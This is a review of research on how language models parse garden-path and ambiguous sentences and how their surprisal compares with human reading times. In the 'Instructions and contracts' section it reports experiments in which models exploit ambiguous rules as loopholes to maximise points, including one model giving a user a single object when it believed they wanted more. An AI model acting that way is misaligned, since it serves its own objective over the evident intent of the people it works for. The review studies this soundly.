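Amouyal and colleagues also compared models with people sentence by sentence and found that, within each model family, larger models more closely matched people in which sentences were hard. It is still unclear why particular sentences are hard. The surprisal of the disambiguating word, measured with Gemma 2 9B, had essentially no correlation with people's accuracy (0.01), and o1-pro found no notable difference when the researchers gave it the easiest and hardest sentences to compare.

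### When "yes" is not a misparse

The accurate answer to the question about the deer is "not necessarily", so someone who parses the sentence correctly and then naturally assumes that the man was hunting the deer gets no credit.

The effect of plausibility looks largely like this kind of assumption. When the plausible noun was replaced, people gained 35 points in the garden-path version and 36 in the reversed one. GPT-4o gained 62 and 71, and o1-preview 21 and 48. If plausible nouns caused errors by making the wrong parse more tempting, the gains should have been larger in the garden-path version, since the reversed version offers no wrong parse. The results fit the researchers' hypothesis as worded, because they expected plausibility to have an effect regardless of the noun's position. But they also mean that plausibility, the strongest factor in the study, may have little to do with parsing.

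Assumptions about the world can't explain every error either. After "The child ran into the woods while the man hunted", 44% of people's answers were wrong, although few people would assume that the man was hunting the child. Participants had five seconds to answer and could no longer see the sentence, so perhaps some answered yes to any question whose words they recognised.

The results for o1-preview are the clearest sign that the question measures something besides misreading. It scored 68.0% on the deer sentences with the garden path and 43.6% without it, so it made more errors where there was nothing to misparse. GPT-5 showed a slight difference in the same direction in the seven-structure study by Amouyal and colleagues. Neither study explains why. A reasoning model may notice that the garden-path sentence is odd, treat the question as a puzzle and answer it strictly, but nobody seems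 to have tested this.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found a related pattern in DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 by measuring how much text it generated before answering questions about pairs like these. R1 generated somewhat more text on average for garden-path sentences. It also generated more for items that people found harder, but the correlation with human accuracy was at least as strong for the versions without a garden path (−0.60) as for those with one (−0.54). Much of the extra text must therefore concern something other than reanalysis, possibly whether to assume what the sentence leaves out.

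Much of the objection doesn't apply to sentences with reflexive verbs, because "no" is the correct answer for them. Reversing the clauses in these sentences raised GPT-4's score from 22% to 83% and the tuned Gemma's from 12% to 90%. A general bias towards "yes" would affect both versions, so it can't produce gaps this large. o1-preview's score rose only from 92% to 99%, so it showed little sign of misreading.

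Some doubt remains even here, because people got over a third of the reversed "wash" sentences wrong, and a few of the items invite a wrong guess. For example, "The patient watched TV while the nurse shaved" brings to mind a nurse shaving a patient, even though grammatically the nurse is the one being shaved.

The reversed sentence is also an imperfect control for a model. The garden-path version contains "the boy washed the dog", which nearly matches the question "Did the boy wash the dog?", and reversing the clauses separates "the boy washed" from "the dog". A model that only checked whether the question's words appeared together would get the garden-path version wrong and the reversed one right without parsing either. Ding's comma control keeps the words in order, which makes word matching a less likely explanation, though the comma still interrupts the sequence.

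### Paraphrases and pictures

In the paraphrase task, where models split each sentence into two, no question suggests an answer, and a model can leave the object out.

When the clauses were reversed, nearly all models scored above 90% on every sentence type. This shows that their "yes" answers about the reversed deer sentence were mostly assumptions. Models that answered "yes" when asked whether the man hunted the deer seldom wrote that he did.

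Every model did worse on garden-path sentences, whatever the noun or verb. Assumptions don't explain this well, because a model could have made the same assumption about the reversed version but rarely wrote it down. The paraphrases and the reflexive verbs are the study's best evidence that models really misparse these sentences.

The paraphrases also suggest that plausibility plays some role after all. Among garden-path sentences, models split those with implausible nouns most accurately, so the noun does seem to affect whether they adopt the wrong parse. Another possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that models don't write "The man hunted the child" because it is too unlike anything in their training data. In that case, plausibility would affect what models write more than how they parse.

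One weakness of the task is that the reversed sentence can be split mechanically at "while", but nothing marks where to split the garden-path version. A model might fail on the garden-path version because it copies neighbouring words together, though parsing this sentence is mostly deciding where to split it.

Cost kept Amouyal and colleagues from collecting their own human paraphrases. Nikole Patson and colleagues had run a paraphrasing task with people in 2009 and got paraphrases like "The boy washed the dog and the dog barked".

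For the last check, the researchers had the image generator DALL-E 3 draw each sentence and sorted the pictures by hand. They counted how many showed the misreading, for instance a man hunting a deer while the deer runs:

| Pictures showing the misreading | Garden path | Clauses reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs like "hunt", plausible noun | 80% | 76% |
| Verbs like "hunt", implausible noun | 40% | 18% |
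| Verbs like "wash" | 75% | 21% |

The first row is nearly useless as evidence of parsing, because any picture of a hunter and a fleeing deer will look as though the man is hunting the deer. The "wash" row is better evidence, since an artist who had understood the sentence could easily draw the boy washing himself and the dog barking nearby. But the results come from a single image generator, because the pictures from the three others the researchers tried were too poor to use.

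### Earlier tests on older models

In *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave four older models (GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Flan-T5 and RoBERTa) 24 of Christianson and colleagues' sentences a few words at a time, and asked the question about the misreading after each addition. Without a comma after the first verb, all four models still favoured "yes" after the disambiguating word. Adding the comma made every model except RoBERTa significantly more accurate, and LLaMA-2's scores came close to people's.

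Even with the comma, LLaMA-2 favoured "yes" until it reached the disambiguating word. The comma had already ruled out "the deer" as the object of "hunted", so the early "yes" was probably also an assumption, made when the text mentioned only a man hunting and a deer.

For GPT-2 and RoBERTa, Li and colleagues also trained a probe, a small add-on that reconstructs a parse from a model's internal states. By the end of the sentence, RoBERTa's reconstructed parse had shifted to the correct one in 46% of sentences without a comma and 63% with one. GPT-2's had in 17% and 50%. RoBERTa was the least human-like model when judged by its answers to the question, but the more human-like of the two when judged by its reconstructed parses. The parse comparison is loose, because the human figures came from answers and paraphrases.

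In *BERT Shows Garden Path Effects*, Irwin, Wilson and Marantz (2023) asked questions about who did what instead of yes/no questions. They used reduced relatives such as "The player tossed the ball interfered with the other team", in which someone tossed the ball to the player. The questions went to four BERT-type models, trained to answer by picking out a stretch of the text, and to 74 people, who typed their answers with the sentence no longer on screen.

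The most revealing question was what the subject of the sentence did. The control version adds "who was" before "tossed", which removes the ambiguity.

| Correct answers | People | BERT base | BERT large | RoBERTa base | RoBERTa large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the subject did, garden path | 32 | 30 | 3 | 33 | 18 |
| Same, with "who was" | 84 | 80 | 88 | 88 | 98 |
| Who did the main action, garden path | 91 | 65 | 68 | 55 | 58 |
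| Same, with "who was" | 95 | 63 | 73 | 63 | 78 |

The first two rows show a large garden-path effect that neither "not necessarily" nor a bias towards "yes" can explain. Causal attention, which makes models process text from left to right, may make the error more likely in chatbots, but it can't be the only cause, because BERT-type models, which can also use later words, made the same error.

When asked who did the main action, people were nearly always right, while the models were often wrong. Adding "who was", which removes the garden path, changed the models' accuracy only modestly, so most of these errors are not due to the garden path. Irwin and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble linking a subject to its verb when a relative clause separates them.

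The two studies disagree about how humanlike the models' errors are. Li and colleagues present their results as evidence that models are becoming useful substitutes for human readers. Irwin and colleagues found that models and people had similar overall accuracy but made different mistakes. People who were wrong usually named the wrong person or action, whereas the models often repeated the whole sentence or a meaningless piece of it. Part of the disagreement comes from the format, because a model that can only answer "yes" or "no" can't repeat the sentence. The format probably matters for RoBERTa large too. That model matched people's average almost exactly when it had been trained to pick answers out of a text, but matched people poorly when Li and colleagues had it fill in a blank with "yes" or "no".

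### Tests without questions

Cao and Schuler (2025), in *Are Larger Language Models Better at Disambiguation?*, object that all three of these question-answering studies examine parsing only indirectly. They had models finish sentences like this one instead:

The householder told the builder that he had arranged to pay that the bill ...

In the correct parse, the householder had arranged to pay a certain builder, and told him something about the bill. At first, "that he had arranged to pay" seems to be what the householder told the builder, but the second "that" rules this out. A model that has reanalysed the sentence should continue with a verb, as in "was fair". One that hasn't may write "in two weeks", as though the householder were paying the bill.

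Across 30 such openings and five families of models, the larger models produced fewer grammatical endings. Larger models usually handle language better, and a follow-up test suggests why they did worse here. When the opening contained a genuine mistake ("The householder had arranged to pay that the bill"), larger models were more likely to carry on as if the extra "that" were a typing error. They may do the same with garden-path sentences, which look like mistakes to many people as well. Like comprehension questions, sentence completion would then count a sensible guess about the writer's intention as a failure to parse. The largest models tested were from the Llama 2 generation, and the researchers say the trend could reverse in larger ones.

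Baitalik and Datta (2026), in *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models*, argue that researchers should track what happens at the disambiguating word and just after it, instead of relying on the final answer. This would help distinguish a model that never corrected its parse from one that corrected it and then made an assumption, since both answer "yes". Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, found signs of more than one reading in a model's internal states, so a model may not have a single parse to correct.

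## What do models do with sentences that stay ambiguous?

Unlike a garden-path sentence, a sentence that stays ambiguous still has two correct parses when it ends. A model that uses either one has parsed the sentence correctly, but its reading may not be the one the writer meant.

### Three kinds of lasting ambiguity

The textbook case is a phrase that can attach to two places:

The man saw the woman with the telescope.

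"The man saw the woman with the telescope" can mean that the man used the telescope or that the woman had it. Linguists call the first reading high attachment, because "with the telescope" attaches to the verb, and the second low attachment, because it attaches to the nearer noun. Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues point out in *Trick or Neat* (2025) that "The man saw the woman with the dress" has the same two parses, but readers don't notice the ambiguity because people don't use a dress to see.

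A relative clause can also attach to two places:

Someone shot the servant of the actress who was on the balcony.

With high attachment the servant was on the balcony, and with low attachment the actress was.

The remaining kind concerns scope, the part of a sentence that a word such as "not", "many" or "each" applies to:

The novel has not been banned in many schools.

"The novel has not been banned in many schools" can mean that many schools have not banned the novel, or that few schools have. Questions can have the same problem. "What activities does each gym offer?" may be a request for a separate list for each gym or for the activities that all the gyms share.

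When context doesn't show which reading the user meant, a model that picks one may get it wrong. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, give the example of asking a film database to "show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. In the database language SQL, the two queries differ by a single pair of brackets. Both return a plausible list of films, so a user who gets the wrong list may never find out.

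The model could ask which reading the user meant, but this adds a turn to the conversation, and asking about every possible ambiguity would be tiresome. Saparina and Lapata prefer that the model list the readings, each with its own answer, so the user can pick one right away.

### AmbiEnt

Research on this usually starts with AmbiEnt, a test set that Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*. It has 1,645 pairs of English sentences, labelled by whether the first sentence makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. About 35% of the pairs have more than one label because a sentence is ambiguous. Suppose the first sentence is "The novel has been banned in many schools" and the second is the one about the novel above. The second is false if it means that few schools have banned the novel, but it may still be true if it means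 that many schools have not. For every ambiguous pair, the test set includes a rewritten sentence for each reading. Linguistics students wrote most of these, and the researchers checked them.

In the first test, models had to produce the rewrites themselves. Crowdworkers accepted 32% of GPT-4's attempts and about 90% of the rewrites in the test set. Trained annotators wrote the test set's rewrites and others corrected them, though the 90% figure is often quoted as the human score. Nobody asked ordinary people to write any, but the crowdworkers showed that people recognise both readings when they see them.

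Even 32% may be too high. "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams" can mean that he ignores her advice in order to follow his dreams, or that she advises him to follow them and he ignores her. ChatGPT produced its two versions by adding "and therefore does follow his dreams" to one and "does not" to the other. Each addition forces a reading, so crowdworkers could accept it, but neither shows what is ambiguous in the original sentence.

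Another test used true-or-false statements about what a sentence may, must or cannot mean. GPT-4 got 63% right, where guessing would give 50%. For 76% of the pairs of readings, it also contradicted itself by agreeing that the sentence might mean either one, that it could only mean the first, and that it could only mean the second.

In the last test, which required no explanation, Liu and colleagues measured whether a model gave reasonable probability to text that continued either reading. Flan-T5, which had written no acceptable rewrites, did best of the four models tested, scoring 81% compared with 33% for guessing. A model's predictions can therefore allow for both readings even if the model can't state them.

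AmbiEnt is a weak test of parsing. In a sample of its ambiguous pairs, only about 9% of the ambiguities were syntactic and 8% concerned scope. Most came from word meanings or from what a speaker implied.

### Where newer models stand

*Trick or Neat* tests syntactic ambiguity separately. Karamolegkou and colleagues took eight ambiguous sentences like the one about the telescope and swapped words to make about 1,100 variants, roughly half of which stayed ambiguous. They then asked four models of about 7 billion parameters whether each variant was ambiguous. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 53%, no better than guessing, and the model that scored 53% answered "yes" to nearly everything. The scoring is also debatable. It counts "with the book" as unambiguous because nobody sees with a book, so a model that answered "ambiguous" because the grammar allows two parses would be marked wrong.

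Probes of the models' internal states distinguished ambiguous from unambiguous variants about 90% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models hold information about ambiguity that they fail to use. But the probing used only variants of the telescope sentence, and a probe that had learned to tell viewing instruments from other objects would do just as well.

Larger models are good at picking the reading that people expect. In *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4 chose the expected attachment in 19 of 20 ambiguous sentences, while a conventional parser did so in 10. Finding every reading is much harder, even for recent models. Saparina and Lapata tested several models on database questions from their test set Ambrosia, where an ambiguous question has two or three readings. They told the models to look for ambiguity and write a query for each reading.

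| Model | Questions with every reading found | Average share of readings found | Clear questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, low effort | 8.4 | 45.6 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 16.0 | 50.3 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.5 | 49.5 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.3 | 46.2 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.8 | 22.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained for the task | 74.1 | 82.4 | 88.7 |

When a question has two or three readings and a model finds half of them, it has usually found only one. Difficulty writing SQL explains only part of this shortfall. If GPT-5.4 at high effort had noticed every reading and made mistakes at the same rate as on clear questions, it would have covered all the readings roughly 60% to 65% of the time. More thinking helped little here, although it had helped GPT-5 a great deal with garden-path sentences. It seems to help models more with finding the one correct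 parse than with keeping track of two.

The last row shows that even a small model can learn the skill. Saparina and Lapata trained the model by rewarding it for covering all the answers to ambiguous questions and for giving no superfluous answers to clear ones. They showed it three ambiguous questions for every clear one. When they instead kept the data's natural proportions, in which most questions were clear, the model found every reading only 9% of the time.

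The comparison favours the trained model, which had been trained on about a thousand ambiguous questions from the same collection. On a different set of database questions, the trained model found every reading 49% of the time, compared with 38% for Qwen3 235B. The ambiguities in that set concern which table or column a word refers to, so the result doesn't show whether the skill carries over to new attachment or scope ambiguities. Ambrosia also includes some questions that are vague rather than ambiguous.

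Newer models aren't always better at spotting ambiguity. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5 14B was the best at identifying ambiguous sentences, ahead of models from the later Qwen3 series. Many models strongly favoured one answer unless they reasoned first.

### Do models follow plausibility?

People often choose between readings by asking which one is more likely to be true. Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, tested whether models do the same with Turkish sentences like this one, given here in English:

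The bodyguard of the model who ran away from reporters was very strong.

Either person could have run away, but fashion models have more reason to avoid reporters than their bodyguards do, so plausibility favours low attachment. Karakaş wrote 20 sentences of this kind and 20 in which plausibility favoured high attachment. All 40 had the same grammatical structure, and neither reading was ever absurd. Separate ratings confirmed which reading was more plausible.

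Eighty-six native speakers read the sentences under time pressure and answered a question about who did the action. For the models, Karakaş compared the probabilities of two short continuations, one for each reading, and counted the more probable one as the model's choice. The table shows the percentage of times each chose high attachment.

| | Plausibility favours low | Plausibility favours high | Change |
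|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26.3 | 65.2 | +38.9 |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B, adapted to Turkish | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Qwen3 30B | 90 | 70 | −20 |

People's choices closely followed plausibility. Turkish GPT-2's choices did not, and the change for the DeepSeek model could have been chance. Qwen3's choices shifted in the opposite direction from people's. That shift could also have been chance when Karakaş counted choices, but it was statistically significant when he compared how strongly the model preferred each continuation.

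The paper's subtitle, "Humans Succeed, Large Language Models Do not", goes further than these results support. Two of the three models are very small by current standards, and Qwen3 was tested on only ten sentences of each kind, so even a shift as large as the human one could easily fail to reach significance. Karakaş limits the conclusion to the models tested. In English garden-path sentences, an implausible noun changed GPT-4o's answers even more than people's, so not all models ignore plausibility. The Turkish result may have more to do with the language, the size of the models or the use of continuations instead of questions.

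A model can be trained to resolve attachment ambiguities in a language other than English. In *A generative-informed neuro-symbolic framework for syntactic ambiguity resolution*, Damom, Shormani and colleagues (2026) trained AraBERT, an Arabic model based on BERT, to choose between two attachments in Arabic noun phrases. It correctly identified 99.7% of the high attachments and 89.3% of the low ones. High attachments made up nearly three quarters of the data, which may explain the difference.

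### Noticing, choosing and asking

None of these attachment tests let a model answer that it was unsure. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared how ten models responded when asked whether a question was ambiguous with how they responded when simply asked the question. Most of the ambiguity came from missing details. For example, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each film version.

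Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked directly whether they were ambiguous. But when asked to answer the questions, they typically did so in over 95% of responses and asked clarifying questions in at most about 5%. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

The gap is probably smaller than those figures suggest. Many models also labeled clear questions ambiguous, so part of their apparent skill at spotting ambiguity came from overusing that label. The instruction to answer may also have discouraged clarifying questions. Su and Cardie blame the gap on training that rewards answers people find useful, but they didn't test this explanation.

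Newer models do the same in conversation. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two open models up to ten turns with a simulated user, without telling them the request was ambiguous. The models usually tried to solve the problem in their first reply and often assumed the wrong meaning. On the hardest set of requests, they made at least one wrong assumption in most conversations.

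Models do much better at spotting ambiguity when someone tells them what to look for. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) planted three ambiguities in each business task and told the models to find exactly three. 92% of the ambiguity types that Claude Sonnet 4.5 named were correct, compared with 88% for GPT-5.1 and 83% for DeepSeek 3.2. The prompt included examples and a list of types to choose from, which real users seldom provide.

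Encouraging a model to be careful can also go too far if it starts treating clear sentences as ambiguous. *Correct-Detect* (2025) tested o3 on pronouns that could refer to more than one person. With one prompt, o3 detected 73% of the ambiguous cases but answered only 42% of the clear ones correctly. With another, it detected 84% and answered 36% of the clear ones correctly.

### Instructions and contracts

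When a model guesses at the meaning of an ambiguous sentence without saying so, the guess matters more if a program acts on it. In *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025), models turned sentences about a business process into formal rules. Given unclear sentences, DeepSeek Chat and GPT-4.1 nano wrote rules every time, while o3 nearly always asked a question or declined to write a rule. The test had only twelve sentences, but it shows that models of the same period can differ widely.

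A model may also have a reason to prefer one reading. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models the rules of a card game and told them to maximize their points. One rule awarded 10 points for a card that is diamond-shaped and has a white background or has the letter H, and 90 points for any other card. A black heart with an H earns 10 points if an H alone qualifies a card for the 10-point group, and 90 if every card in that group must be diamond-shaped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described both readings and claimed 90 points.

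Each rule also appeared with the payouts swapped, so a model that always grouped the words the same way would score 50 out of 100. The stronger models scored above 50, and Claude scored highest, but all of them fell well short of 100. They followed the rules when only one outcome was possible, which suggests that they weren't just picking the larger number. A made-up tax rule gave similar results, but these are harder to interpret because many models treated the government as wanting the taxpayer to pay less.

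The experiment shows that a model can find a second reading when that reading helps it meet its goal. It doesn't show that models look for loopholes uninvited, because these models had been instructed to maximise their points. Choi and colleagues found the same with a vague word. They told Llama 3.1 70B to keep as many objects as possible while complying with requests. In 318 of 480 trials, it gave exactly one object to a user who asked for "some". In answer to a separate question, it always predicted that the user wanted more than one.

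Real contracts and statutes contain grammatical ambiguities too, and some judges have considered asking chatbots what a text would mean to an ordinary reader. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tests this idea by comparing models' yes-or-no answers with people's on 138 items based on insurance contracts. It concludes that "large-scale pretraining is not sufficient" for the job. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that the leading models' answers partly track human judgments and vary less with the prompt's wording than smaller models' answers do, but are still sometimes implausible. It suggests that judges use a model at most to generate arguments for and against a reading, and check each argument themselves. These tests also cover disputes over single words, such as what counts as "landscaping", so they are only indirect evidence about grammatical ambiguity.

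## Are models surprised at the words where human readers slow down?

Comprehension questions show what a model makes of a complete sentence. Surprisal shows what it expected just before a particular word.

The surprisal of a word w is

s(w) = −log₂ P(w | context)

where P(w | context) is the probability the model gives the word after everything that precedes it. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. The term suggests a feeling, but it refers only to this number.

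Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives "ran" a probability of 1/4 after "While the man hunted, the deer" and 1/64 when the comma is missing. The surprisal is 2 bits with the comma and 6 bits without it. The garden-path effect is the difference, 4 bits.

The 4 bits could arise like this. Without the comma, the model gives the correct parse a probability of only 1/16. "Ran" has a probability of 1/4 under that parse and is impossible under the wrong one, so its overall probability is 1/16 × 1/4 = 1/64. The factor of 1/16 accounts for the 4 bits. Real models don't keep a list of parses and their probabilities, but the calculation shows why researchers treat surprisal as evidence about parsing.

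### From bits to milliseconds

Surprisal theory holds that the time people need to process a word rises in proportion to its surprisal. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026) sets out the reasoning behind the theory. John Hale, who proposed it in 2001, showed that, for a given grammar, a word's surprisal reflects how much probability had belonged to parses that the word rules out. Roger Levy, who generalised it in 2008, showed without assuming any particular grammar that a word's surprisal also equals the size of the change in a reader's beliefs about the sentence.

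If surprisal theory is right, garden paths need no special explanation. In this theory, readers assign probabilities to several parses at once, and "ran" takes longer to read only because it was improbable. Frazier and Rayner instead proposed that readers commit to one parse and repair it when it fails.

Testing this requires probabilities for very unlikely words, which researchers can't get by asking people to guess the next word. A hundred people's guesses can't distinguish a word with a one-in-a-thousand chance from one with a one-in-100,000 chance, although in the theory they are almost 7 bits apart. Researchers therefore use a language model's probabilities as a stand-in for people's expectations.

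They also need to convert bits of surprisal into reading time. They record how long people take to read each word of ordinary sentences, then estimate how many extra milliseconds go with each extra bit, controlling for the word's length, frequency and position. They include the surprisal of the preceding words because a slowdown often shows up a word or two late. Then they apply the same rate to garden-path sentences. Under the theory, difficulty has only one source, so the rate should be the same for both kinds of sentence.

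Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, give a simplified version of the calculation for GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. Readers take about 2 milliseconds longer for each bit of GPT-2's surprisal. In a reduced relative, the disambiguating word and the two after it have about 4 bits more surprisal than in the unambiguous version. The predicted slowdown is therefore about 8 milliseconds, but people slow down by more than 300.

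### How far the predictions fall short

The human figure comes from Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*. They had 2,000 people read sentences by pressing a key to reveal each word, and used the time between presses as the reading time. The garden paths came in sets like this one:

- The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm. (reduced relative: someone fed the girl the lamb)
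- When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm. (subject/object)
- The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm. (NP/S)

All three have the same disambiguating word, "remained", followed by the same two words, so differences between them can't come from the vocabulary at that point. Each person read only four sentences of each kind, to limit the effects of practice. Earlier experiments had used far fewer readers and could not establish which garden path was hardest.

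The slowdown was largest on the word after "remained". Compared with the unambiguous versions, people took 202 milliseconds longer in reduced relatives, 150 in subject/object sentences and 64 in NP/S sentences. GPT-2 correctly predicted a slowdown in all three, but only about a thirtieth of the human one for reduced relatives (7 milliseconds) and about a tenth for NP/S sentences. An older kind of network trained on Wikipedia did no better.

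Besides getting the size of the effect wrong, both models predicted roughly equal difficulty for the three structures, whereas people found some clearly harder than others. Within a single structure, surprisal accounted for at most about half of the explainable variation in how hard people found particular sentences.

Word surprisal may be too coarse a measure, since a word can be improbable because of its meaning as well as its grammar. Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022) instead measured how unexpected the word's grammatical role was, in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*. This "syntactic surprisal" also rose at the disambiguating word and not before it, so it responds to the garden path. According to Huang and colleagues, it brings the predicted slowdowns somewhat closer to those of human readers, but they are still far too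 small.

### Looking back

Key presses can't show what readers do with the extra time. For *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading the same kinds of sentences with the whole sentence in view. They compared the recordings with 409 sets of surprisal values from models of various designs and sizes. The table gives the average garden-path effect across the three structures, next to the closest or largest prediction from any of the main models.

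| Garden-path effect | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the disambiguating word when the eyes then moved on | +17 ms | +12 ms |
| Same, next word | +16 ms | +12 ms |
| How often the eyes jumped back from the disambiguating word | +92% | +8% |
| Same, next word | +102% | +21% |
| Time until readers moved past the disambiguating word, when they did jump back | +313 ms | +29 ms |
| Same, next word | +584 ms | +29 ms |

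Surprisal predicted the slowdown fairly well when readers kept going without looking back at earlier words. The main exception was the word after the disambiguating word in reduced relatives, where people slowed by 33 milliseconds and GPT-2 predicted 11. When readers did look back, surprisal predicted almost none of the extra time.

The conversion rate can't be the whole problem. The largest surprisal in the test sentences, from the model with the highest rate, was 25 bits. Even at a generous 12.4 milliseconds per bit, that is only 310 milliseconds, well short of 584. A curved relationship, in which each extra bit adds more time than the last, wouldn't help either. After words with a surprisal between 12 and 15 bits, readers who looked back took about 800 milliseconds to move on in ordinary sentences and about 1,840 in garden paths. A formula based on surprisal alone has to predict the same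 time for both.

Timkey and colleagues interpret this as two processes, with surprisal capturing the difficulty of an unexpected word and rereading reflecting the extra work when a parse fails. This is plausible, but the comparison groups trials by whether readers reread. Those who didn't may have reanalysed the sentence easily, but they may also have had the right parse already or failed to notice the problem.

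A better model probably won't close the gap. The models with more parameters and training data usually predict text better, but they predicted smaller garden-path effects. One likely reason is that a good predictor assigns some probability to rare continuations, including the one in a garden-path sentence.

The gap may arise because models and people expect different words. In that case, surprisal theory could be right and the models a poor stand-in for readers. Alternatively, people may do something at the disambiguating word that no measure of expectation captures. Three studies from 2026 test these explanations.

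### Do models keep too many parses open?

People may be able to hold only one or two parses in mind, while a model can allow for many. "Remained" would therefore be less surprising to a model that still gave the correct parse some probability than to a reader who had dropped it. Limiting the model to a few parses should then produce an effect closer in size to the one seen in people.

Researchers can't set the number of parses an ordinary language model keeps, because its parses are implicit. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen used recurrent neural network grammars, which build explicit parses and predict the next word from them. After each word, the program kept only the most probable parses. The researchers varied how many it kept, from 1 to 1,000, and repeated the test with 20 trained models.

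Keeping fewer parses did increase the effect, which was largest with limits of about 2 to 10 parses. It was smallest with only one parse, because the models then parsed even the unambiguous sentences badly, and "remained" was about equally unexpected in the ambiguous and unambiguous sentences. But at every limit, the predicted slowdown was a small fraction of the slowdown in human readers.

They then took the idea to its extreme by removing every parse in which the girl receives the lamb, leaving only the wrong reading. The predicted effect was still far too small. In the invented example, "ran" would have infinite surprisal if only the wrong parse were left, because that parse makes the word impossible. The real models gave "remained" some probability even when it made the sentence ungrammatical, so they assigned it too little surprisal however many parses they kept.

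This is good evidence against the explanation, at least for this kind of model. The results on ordinary sentences didn't fit the explanation either, because surprisal matched human reading times better when the models kept more parses. If people had a fixed limit of a few parses, the same small number should have worked best for both garden-path and ordinary sentences.

### Can training produce a human-sized effect?

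Yoshida and colleagues asked whether any language model could have surprisal values that match human reading times in garden-path sentences. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on the sentences and reading times from the 2,000-reader benchmark so that each model's surprisal predicted the times better. A penalty kept the conversion rate, in milliseconds per bit of surprisal, close to its original value. Without the penalty, training could inflate the fit by lowering surprisal elsewhere in the sentence, which raises the conversion rate.

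They tested each model on sentences left out of its training. These shared neither their ambiguous verbs nor the three words starting at the disambiguating word with the training sentences. For the word after the disambiguating word, the table shows how much of the human slowdown the smallest GPT-2 predicted.

| Structure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced relative | 7% | 73% |
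| Subject/object | 15% | 73% |
| NP/S | 19% | 83% |

The trained model also ranked the three structures in the same order as human readers. Training on reduced relatives alone raised the predicted slowdown for NP/S sentences from about 10 to 52 milliseconds, so the model had learned something more general than how to recognise one pattern. The models even became better at predicting reading times in ordinary stories.

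Although their new probabilities fit human behaviour better, the models became worse at predicting the text itself. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. On a set of stories, the smallest model's perplexity rose from 53 to 80, which is about 0.6 bits of extra surprisal per token.

The researchers also tried to train the models to reproduce a slowdown that surprisal theory isn't meant to explain. People read the verb more slowly in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator", and many researchers attribute this to memory. When the predictions didn't use the surprisal of earlier words, even the best trained model reproduced only 22% of the difference, and the training usually made predictions for ordinary text worse. So the method can't make surprisal match every kind of reading difficulty, at least with this little data.

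The result undermines the argument that no model could succeed because current models fail. But it doesn't show that readers' expectations resemble those of the trained model. Training on reading times could make the model's probabilities reflect the time readers spend reanalyzing a sentence, since the training doesn't distinguish that time from time spent on an unexpected word. The reading times also came from key presses, so the study doesn't show whether the trained models could predict who looks back and for how long.

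Yoshida and colleagues argue more broadly that no result may be able to refute surprisal theory if researchers can train a model in any way they like, because they may always be able to build one whose probabilities fit the data. They suggest limiting the training, for example to the amount of text a person encounters, or requiring evidence that the brain represents the competing parses.

### Is it the change of parse that takes time?

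Two words can differ greatly in surprisal and still leave the reader with the same parse. "Table" is a more surprising ending than "cat" for "The dog chased the", but the sentence structure is the same. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, propose that reading time in garden-path sentences depends on how much the reader's beliefs about structure change.

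In the invented example without the comma, "ran" raises the probability of the correct parse from 1/16 to 1. This change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 4 bits and accounts for 4 of the 6 bits of surprisal at "ran". The other 2 bits remain even when the structure is known, because "ran" is only one of several verbs that could follow. Here the change of belief equals the garden-path effect. In a real model the two can differ, because the probability of a parse never reaches 1 and how predictable the word is given the structure also varies between sentences.

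The researchers trained a parser to estimate the probability of every possible structure for a sentence with the later words hidden. They measured how much these probabilities changed at each word, using a family of divergences with an adjustable parameter, α. As α approaches 1, the measure becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Higher values of α give more weight to changes among the most likely parses.

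They compared this change in belief with word surprisal and a version of syntactic surprisal. Only the change in belief correctly predicted the order of difficulty for human readers across the three types of garden path, with NP/S easiest and reduced relatives hardest. It did so even when the researchers estimated the conversion to reading time from ordinary sentences alone. Higher values of α fitted better, which would make sense if readers keep track of only the most likely parses.

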